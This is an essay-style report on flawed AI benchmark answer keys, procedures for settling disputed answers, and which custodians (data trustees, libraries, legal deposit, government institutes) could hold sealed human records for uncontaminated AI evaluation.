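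OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that some tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes passed. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while the AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. This gap is a reason not to leave the audit to AI, since these faults raise the models' scores.

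### How to settle a disagreement

The evaluator should decide on the procedure before seeing which answers are in dispute, and can usually start with the cheapest step:

1. Recheck the source. The evaluator confirms that the question has one answer, that nobody miscopied it, and that the grader compared the two answers properly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes checking every multiple-choice question that no more than one model got right against the original exam papers. This turned up two wrong keys in a high-school statistics exam, while other flagged questions were simply hard.
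2. Find a second independent record, such as another laboratory's value or a letter from someone else who was there. A later book that copied the first record doesn't count.
3. Repeat the measurement if the thing still exists.
4. Ask experts who don't know which answer came from the AI. Each should work out an answer alone before seeing either one, because an expert who knows the AI's answer may search for mistakes only until the two match.
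5. Check the answer by machine, if it is a proof or a program. Where this is possible, it should come first.

The experts need the right speciality. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) corrected a benchmark of scientific programming in *SciCode-Verified* and found that 78% of the faults that had lowered scores required specialised knowledge of physics or mathematics to spot. Models that had solved 45% to 60% of the smaller problems before the corrections solved 84% to 98% afterwards.

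The available steps depend on the subject:

| Question | Second record | Repeat measurement | Blind experts | Machine check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a theorem true? | Another proof | Not applicable | To check the wording | Yes |
| Does a program work? | Another program for the same task | Run it again | To judge the requirements | Often |
| At what temperature does a compound melt? | Another laboratory's value | Yes | Rarely needed | No |
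| Does a patient have cancer? | Biopsy or later scan | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| When did a battle take place? | Another document | No | To weigh the documents | No |
| What does a person value? | Earlier interviews | Ask again, though views change | No | No |

If no step settles the matter, the evaluator should leave the question out of the score and say so. Zhai and colleagues did this for 689 questions, noting what expertise each would need. Among the questions that failed their first check, they left fewer than 4% of the mathematics answers undecided, but between two-thirds and three-quarters of those in physics, engineering and the humanities. Ansari and colleagues settled many physics questions, so some of this uncertainty comes from who was available to check.

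A harder problem arises when no expert can work out the answer. Several specialists may still be able to rule out wrong ones, as a cardiologist can say that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate accuracy from such judgements. Suppose each question has K options and a specialist rules out one of the K − 1 wrong ones at random. A model that answers wrongly will pick that option once in every K − 1 times. If it picks the excluded option on a share m of all questions, its accuracy is therefore

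1 − (K − 1) × m

With five options and m at 3%, the model is right 88% of the time. The evaluator needs about 4.4 times as many of these judgements as ordinary answers to reach the same precision. The estimate is wrong if specialists mostly rule out the obviously silly options.

### Where a machine can do the checking

The objection to human records is right in formal mathematics, where nobody needs an answer key. A mathematician or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in the language of a proof checker such as Lean, and a small program checks whether every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If the proof passes, the theorem is true even if no mathematician can follow the argument. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, among the open problems that AI agents have solved. No human record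 could have supplied the answer in advance, but the proof has a formal version.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone writes "every number of this kind is even" but defines the kind so that no such number exists, the checker will accept a trivial proof. Reading the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who understands the original question.

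A machine can also check a lot of code without a human solution. To test a sorting program, for example, another program can confirm that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. For some programs, a formal proof can cover every possible input. But no checker can determine whether the customer wanted the list sorted by date or by name. Some SWE-bench tests wrongly enforced requirements of this kind that the task had never stated.

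### Where nothing replaces a human record

An AI might use other notes to infer what a patient told a nurse last Tuesday, and might even be right more often than the nurse's memory, but checking the inference requires a recording, a witness or a note from the time. In *TamilEOT*, seven other labellers all disagreed with three of the 197 human labels for telephone clips. Listening to the clips again showed that the three human labels were wrong, which nobody could have established from the labels alone.

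Some questions need a judgement because there is no fact to look up. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI. The researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion and, for judgements they felt strongly about, 68% afterwards. The estimate rose to 77% for the final 92 pairs of proposals, which included only pairs whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Researchers were compared with others from a different discussion, so the rise doesn't just reflect people giving way to their partners.

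If one proposal in each pair is better and researchers' mistakes are unrelated, 77% agreement means that each researcher picks the better one about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A perfect judge would then match the labels only 87% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%, so unreliable labels can't explain most of its shortfall. Unreliable labels would matter much more for a model that scored 85%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out the same difficulty in medicine, where an independent doctor's score also falls when doctors disagree about the reference answers.

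Evaluators could eventually test a research proposal by carrying it out, but they can't test answers to questions about values that way. Suppose residents say they would rather keep a park than build a clinic there. An AI might change their minds by showing that they have overestimated how many people use the park. But if they still prefer the park, an AI that claims they prefer the clinic is wrong.

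### Errors that agreement hides

A procedure for resolving disagreements can't catch errors that the AI and the record share. Suppose 50 of 1,000 women have heart disease, but their doctors expect it mainly in men and diagnose only 30. A model trained on such diagnoses finds the same 30 and scores 100% against the record, while 20 ill women go untreated. More doctors with the same expectations wouldn't help, just as extra AI judges add little when they share their errors. To find the missed cases, the hospital would have to scan a random sample of the women, including those whom both the doctors and the model considered healthy. A sample of 200 would contain about four of the missed cases.

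Some records leave people out altogether. If a village's only surviving register lists taxpayers, and its midwives paid no tax, a historian and an AI may both wrongly conclude from it that no midwives lived there. They can discover the omission by learning why the clerk compiled the register or by consulting a different kind of source, such as burial records or a court case in which a midwife gave evidence, but not by rereading the register. An evaluator who builds a test from the register should state whom it covers and avoid drawing conclusions about anyone else.

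Research papers have gaps too, because an idea that nobody pursued leaves no result. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well AI agents anticipate what researchers go on to study, and it treats a match as agreement with their choices, not as proof of merit. An unmatched proposal might be a good idea that everyone overlooked. In a blind comparison, experts judged the AI's unmatched proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that also had no match. But experts trained in the same field may overlook the same ideas, so carrying out a few of the rejected proposals would be a better test.

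## Who should hold the records, and on what terms

An auditor can settle a disputed answer only if someone still has the original record and will show it. Whoever holds the record also decides whether AI developers may see it before the test, which can make it useless for testing. Libraries, publishers, hospitals and AI companies each hold part of the human record on their own terms. Most proposals for changing this began with a concern that newcomers to the AI industry will run out of clean text to train on, rather than a concern about evaluation.

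### A trustee for human data

Burden, Chiodo and colleagues propose a "data trustee" in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*. This independent body would store the data that survives from before 2022, add newer data it can verify as human, and let developers train on all of it.

Burden and colleagues argue mainly that newcomers will struggle to compete with established AI companies. Because AI text is spreading across the web, a company that starts collecting now gets a worse training set than one that collected before 2022. Companies that ran email, messaging or photo-storage services also hold old human material that was never public. Established AI companies have millions of users who rate chatbot answers for free. A newcomer can't attract those users without a good model, and finds it harder to build a good model without their ratings. Burden and colleagues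 fear that investment alone may not overcome these advantages, because the supply of text from before 2022 is fixed.

Access to old human text may be less of a barrier than claimed. Anyone can download Common Crawl's old snapshots of the web, and research on model collapse suggests that keeping old human text in the training data limits the damage. The argument that access is a barrier is stronger for private messages and user ratings, which have no public substitute.

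European competition law offers a newcomer three ways to demand access to data, and Burden and colleagues find all of them limited. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, such as a contract that stops a publisher from licensing its archive to anyone else. Regulators can also make access a condition of approving a merger. These two are fairly easy to use, but only when there is an agreement or a merger to challenge.

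A company that keeps its data to itself would usually fall under Article 102, which bans the abuse of a dominant position. The newcomer has to show that the company dominates a market and is abusing that position by refusing access, and the refusal must have no good justification. The company can reply that copyright, trade secrets or its users' privacy prevent it from sharing. Such cases take years, and a newcomer that wins may still have to argue over whether it gets a copy of the data or only a connection to it.

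Germany introduced a rule specifically for data access in 2021, but it has not yet proved effective. Few start-ups that depend on venture capital want to spend years suing a large technology company. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, would be easier to adapt because it already contains rules on data access, though it doesn't directly address AI.

### Terms borrowed from seed banks

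Burden and colleagues look instead to treaties on genetic resources. Under the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, a company that wants to study a plant from another country generally needs that country's consent and must agree on how to share the benefits. The plant treaty run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization pools the seeds of major crops, and breeders take samples under one standard contract. A breeder who sells a resulting variety but restricts others from using it for research and breeding must pay roughly 0.8% of sales into a common fund.

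The data trustee would be closer to the pooled system. An international organisation might hold the data, and a global fund would collect a royalty each time a developer trained on it. The royalty could depend on how important the training was to a commercial product, and non-commercial research could be free. The fund would pay for upkeep and pass some of the money to the main contributors. Companies with large collections of old data would have to share them for reasonable costs, not a monopoly price.

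The seed treaty shows why relying on royalties is risky. Breeders paid very little into its fund during the first decade, partly because new varieties take years to develop and breeders can often get seeds elsewhere. AI developers can also use other sources, and nobody can reliably measure how much one collection contributed to a model.

A fee based on costs would be easier to calculate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sustaining Scientific Collections in the Age of AI* recommends that museums, seed banks and other scientific collections charge companies that train for-profit models but keep non-commercial research free. Major US research facilities already charge commercial users the full cost of the services they use, but don't depend on those users for most of their income, so they can lose a customer without having to close.

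Burden and colleagues admit that a badly designed or badly run trustee would be dangerous. A central store of people's messages would threaten their privacy. Attackers could steal, leak or contaminate the data. The trustee would also have to remain honest, well funded and politically independent for decades. National libraries already face some of these risks. A ransomware attack on the British Library in October 2023 cut readers off from its electronic collections for months.

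Collection poses another problem, because much of the trustee's old data would come from the companies that evaluators want to test. Burden and colleagues point out that anyone can easily change a file's date stamp. A company could hand over an altered or incomplete collection, and the trustee might not notice unless it had an earlier timestamp or a second copy to compare it with.

### What changes when the purpose is evaluation

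The trustee would let every developer train on its data, but data works as a held-out test only while developers have no access to it. Federated learning, one of the methods Burden and colleagues suggest, doesn't resolve this conflict. It trains a model where the data is stored, so the developer never receives a copy. That helps protect privacy, but the model still learns from the data, which spoils the test.

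Tests need far less material than training does. An evaluator needs about 1,070 questions to measure a score to within three percentage points. Four tests a year for 25 years, with new questions each time, would use about 107,000 questions. If each question came from a different document, the tests would use about 0.6% of a collection of 18 million items. The trustee could choose those documents at random, seal them, and then open the other 99.4% for training.

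The trustee has to set this reserve aside before it admits the first developer. It also has to choose documents that don't exist elsewhere, because sealing one copy of a published novel achieves nothing if a company has already scanned another. Unpublished letters, case notes and field records are much better, provided nobody has quoted them at length.

A small reserve is easier to guard than a store of everyone's messages, but tampering with it does more harm. Fifty altered answers could move the score on a 1,000-question test by five percentage points. The reserve also needs stricter rules on AI contamination than training data does. Burden and colleagues think data from as late as 2024 might be clean enough for training, but an evaluator needs to know where each answer came from.

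Royalties also create a conflict of interest. Suppose the trustee costs €10 million a year to run and one developer's royalties cover €4 million of that. If that developer does badly on a test and stops buying data, the trustee loses 40% of its income. A compulsory levy on all large developers would avoid this, because they would owe the same amount whatever the tests found. An endowment would make the trustee even more independent, but storage and staff costs would make it expensive.

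### A national reserve or a shared library

The technologist Matt Webb has proposed that countries build a "strategic fact reserve". *The time to prepare is now* quotes his argument that fully developed AI will probably be about as critical as GPS. Webb thinks it very unlikely that the Internet Archive will disappear or that copyright law will block training. He wants countries to prepare anyway, because with training data "you can't spend your way out of the problem in the future". He would start by taking a snapshot of the internet and putting it in the care of librarians and archivists.

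*mutually assured distraction*, a reply to Webb, objects that he worries about corporate monopolies but proposes national ones instead of a shared, open resource. This is a good objection when the data is used for training. For evaluation, separate reserves would have one advantage, because a government that altered its snapshot would risk exposure when someone compared it with another country's. But a snapshot of the public web would make a poor held-out test, because developers have already trained on much of it.

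The Public Interest Corpus is closer to the shared resource that Webb's critic wants. Authors Alliance, a US non-profit, and Northeastern University began planning it in December 2024 with money from the Mellon Foundation. It is meant to give academic and non-profit researchers large collections of books for AI training and other computational work. Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* (2026), which announced the final report, recommends working with an existing library service and names HathiTrust as a natural candidate. The project was still looking for money to begin.

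HathiTrust is a non-profit collaboration of academic and research libraries that preserves more than 18 million digitised items. According to HathiTrust, most of its members pay between $6,600 and $13,000 a year, so no single member can close it by leaving. Its Board of Governors and programme committee come from the member libraries.

The planned terms would make the corpus fairly easy to inspect. Authors Alliance's *Releasing The Public Interest Corpus Principles and Goals* (2025) commits the project to openness about what the corpus contains, how it changes and what agreements the project makes. *A Framework for Books and AI in the Public Interest* (Cohen, 2026), by one of the report's four co-authors, describes a secure environment that would check users' identities and guard against copyright infringement. Researchers have already designed a similar system for HathiTrust's books, in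 which a virtual computer is disconnected from the network before the analysis starts so that nobody can copy the text out. An evaluator could run a model on sealed records inside such a system and release only the scores.

Copyright is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Authors Alliance cites a line of US rulings that treat computational analysis of books as fair use, including the 2025 decision on Anthropic's book scanning. The main counterexample is *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* (2025), in which a company copied legal material to train a competing research tool. A non-commercial test would be very different from that. Contracts may be a bigger problem, because some libraries accepted restrictions when Google paid to digitise their books.

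The corpus would still suit training better than sealed testing, since developers can buy most published books elsewhere. Evaluators could use it to check a disputed quotation or date, as long as they didn't assume the AI had never seen the books.

### Why some libraries treat training as irreversible

Libraries' unpublished collections are better material for sealed tests, and in March 2026 a group of libraries and archives drew up shared rules for them. The *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026) calls AI training "a disposition decision, not an access decision". Disposition is the archivist's term for deciding what finally happens to a record, such as transferring or destroying it. Unlike a letter given to a reader, what a model learns from the letter can't be returned to the library.

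Leo Lo, the University of Virginia librarian who coordinates the statement, explains the reasoning in *Memory Without Origin* (Lo, 2026). A system that searches a collection and cites what it finds can show which document it used, and the library can later withdraw that document. After ordinary training, nobody can reliably trace an answer to one document. Lo also warns that a library may give away training rights without noticing. If a company pays to digitise a collection and keeps a copy with no limits on its use, it can train on the copy later.

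A company can't undo training a model on the collection, but it can leave the collection out of the training data for its next model. Even then, an evaluator couldn't be sure the next model had learned nothing from the collection, because developers often train new models partly on the output of older ones.

Institutions that sign the statement agree to sort requests into retrieval, fine-tuning, general training and evaluation. They also agree to negotiate digitisation and AI rights separately, and to presume against broad commercial training when they can't keep meaningful control. They may share information about the kinds of requests they receive, but not prices. The commitments are voluntary, and any institution can withdraw from them or approve any request. They run for 12 months from 3 April 2026 and lapse unless the participants renew them.

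Treating evaluation as a separate category is sensible, but doing so doesn't protect the records. If a developer runs the test on its own computers, it receives the questions and may keep them. Libraries need to ask who will run the model, what the logs will contain and when they will be deleted.

Other library advocates think such controls are a mistake. Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026) accepts the concerns about donors and communities but argues that some of the proposed policies are the wrong response. The objection is strongest for widely available books, since refusing access to one copy mostly inconveniences researchers, but the statement excludes those books. When a box of letters exists nowhere else, a library can keep the text out of a model by refusing access.

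### Collections backed by the state

Legal deposit laws require publishers to give designated libraries a copy of what they publish. France introduced the first in 1537, and British law has covered websites and e-books since 2013. Taxpayers fund the libraries, and publishers pay to supply the copies. In Britain, readers generally have to visit a deposit library to read electronic material, and each library can show an item to only one reader at a time.

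These laws can let deposit libraries collect material that a voluntary archive can't. By April 2026, 241 websites, 23 of them belonging to news organisations, were blocking the Internet Archive's crawler over fears of AI training (Wired figures, cited in Fortune, 2026). The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director Pushes Back on AI Scraping Fears Driving Archive Blocks* quotes the director calling these fears "understandable, but unfounded". Where the law covers a publisher's website, the publisher can't lawfully refuse a deposit library in the same way.

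Legal deposit covers published works, which developers can usually get elsewhere. Deposit libraries also receive books written by AI, and deposit alone doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote a book. The legal duty to deposit is also less secure in some places than in others. In 2023 a US appeals court ruled that the government couldn't demand free printed copies from a small publisher under threat of a fine.

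Government evaluation institutes are better placed to keep a test secret. NIST already runs closed tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before their release. Governments fund and direct these institutes. Outsiders usually can't inspect a live test, so they must trust a government that may also be promoting its AI industry or buying the models. An institute could reduce that problem by publishing a hash of each test beforehand and releasing the questions when it retires the test.

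| Design | Who would pay | Who would decide | Who could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trustee | Developers, through royalties | A trusted body, perhaps an international organisation | Not settled |
| Strategic fact reserve | Governments | Governments | Probably few outsiders |
| Public Interest Corpus | Not settled; Mellon paid for the planning | Probably a library body, with advice from its users | Approved researchers |
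| Libraries' statement | Each library's usual funders | Each library | Usually the library's readers |
| Legal deposit | Taxpayers and publishers | National libraries, under statute | Readers, often only on site |
| Evaluation institute | Taxpayers | Governments | Usually only staff and approved partners |

### Whether to collect the AI era

Collectors also differ over how recent a useful record can be. John Graham-Cumming's catalogue of "low-background" sources lists material from before the surge of AI text in 2022. That cutoff is simple for evaluators to apply, but *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* notes that old material becomes outdated as the world changes.

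Mark Graham, who directs the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, is collecting AI output. *Ask Me Twice* (Graham, 2026) describes his project, which puts questions to many chatbots on a regular schedule and saves the answers. According to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *The Internet Archive Now Captures AI-Generated Content (Including Google's AI Overviews)*, the team writes hundreds of prompts a day based on the news.

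Archived chatbot answers can't serve as human ground truth, but they can help an evaluator find AI contamination. Suppose that in March a chatbot gives the wrong date for a bridge collapse, and in June three reference sites publish the same wrong date. The archived answer gives the evaluator a possible source for the mistake. The sites might all have used an older faulty source, though, so the evaluator would still have to look for one.

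Asking a chatbot the same question many times matters because its answers vary. If it gives a particular wrong date 5% of the time, the error probably won't appear when the question is asked once. Asking 50 times gives a 92% chance of recording the error at least once (1 − 0.95^50), if the answers are independent.

An archive should collect both human writing and AI output, but store them separately and label the AI output when it arrives. It should also keep material of uncertain origin, because a later researcher may find the author's notes and prove that a person wrote it.

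### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act helps with labelling AI output but does little to preserve human records. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. According to ERA Portal Austria's *EC publishes first draft of Code of Practice* (2026), organisations that use AI professionally must also clearly label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had a grace period until 2 December, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

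Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The European Commission has approved a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply.

Evaluators can't treat a missing label or mark as proof that a person wrote a text. The software company Usercentrics notes that publishers don't have to label AI-assisted text if a person has reviewed it before publication and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The marking duty also exempts tools that only help with standard editing, and marks can disappear when people copy or retype text.

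Article 10 of the Act comes closest to a rule about ground truth. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to train and test them on relevant and representative data and to document where the data came from. But the EU has postponed these duties for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cobalt. Burden and colleagues say that Article 10 binds developers, not the companies that supply the data.

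Another 2026 change may push developers away from human records. CMS, also a law firm, reports that developers may use sensitive personal data to look for bias only when less intrusive options, such as anonymised or synthetic data, aren't enough. This protects patients, but synthetic test cases may share the errors of the model that generated them. A developer that wants to use real records will have to explain why synthetic ones fall short.

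The Act doesn't require anyone to preserve data from before 2022, share it with a competitor or set part of it aside for tests. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, but a summary won't show whether the data included a particular letter. The most capable models must undergo evaluation, but the Act doesn't specify whether the reference answers should come from people.

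### Four questions for any custodian

Evaluators can compare the designs by asking whether the developer under test could read the records, alter them, cut off their funding or train on them. A custodian needs protection on all four points. Korea's Joseon dynasty barred the king from reading the drafts of his annals, but he controlled the historians' jobs and could still put pressure on them.

| Design | Read? | Alter? | Defund? | Train? |
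|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data trustee | Yes | Yes, before handing over its own data | Yes, if royalties are the main income | Yes |
| Strategic fact reserve | Probably | Unlikely | Only by lobbying | Probably |
| Public Interest Corpus | Mostly, in other copies | Unlikely | Only if it becomes a major funder | Mostly, from other copies |
| Unpublished collections under the libraries' statement | Only if the library allows it | Unlikely | Partly, if it pays for digitisation | Only if the library allows it |
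| Legal deposit | Mostly, in other copies | Only its own publications | Only by lobbying | Mostly, from other copies |
| Evaluation institute | Not while the test is sealed | Unlikely | Only by lobbying | Not while the test is sealed |

The data trustee does worst because Burden and colleagues designed it to give developers access. Unpublished collections and evaluation institutes do best, and they can complement each other. Libraries have original records but seldom have the staff or computers to test a leading model. An institute can run the test, but it has few original records of its own, and a new government could close it.

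A library could keep the originals and seal a random sample before any company saw the collection. The institute would write questions from part of the sample and run the models on computers with no outside connection. A second library in another country would hold an encrypted copy, so neither the institute nor its government could quietly change an answer. Auditors from outside both governments could inspect the questions after each test.

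Developers would pay a fixed levy and have no say in how the library or the institute spent it. A company that provided 40% of the levy would still owe that money after a bad result. But it could refuse to submit its model, so the arrangement would need either a law that makes testing compulsory or large customers who won't buy an untested model.
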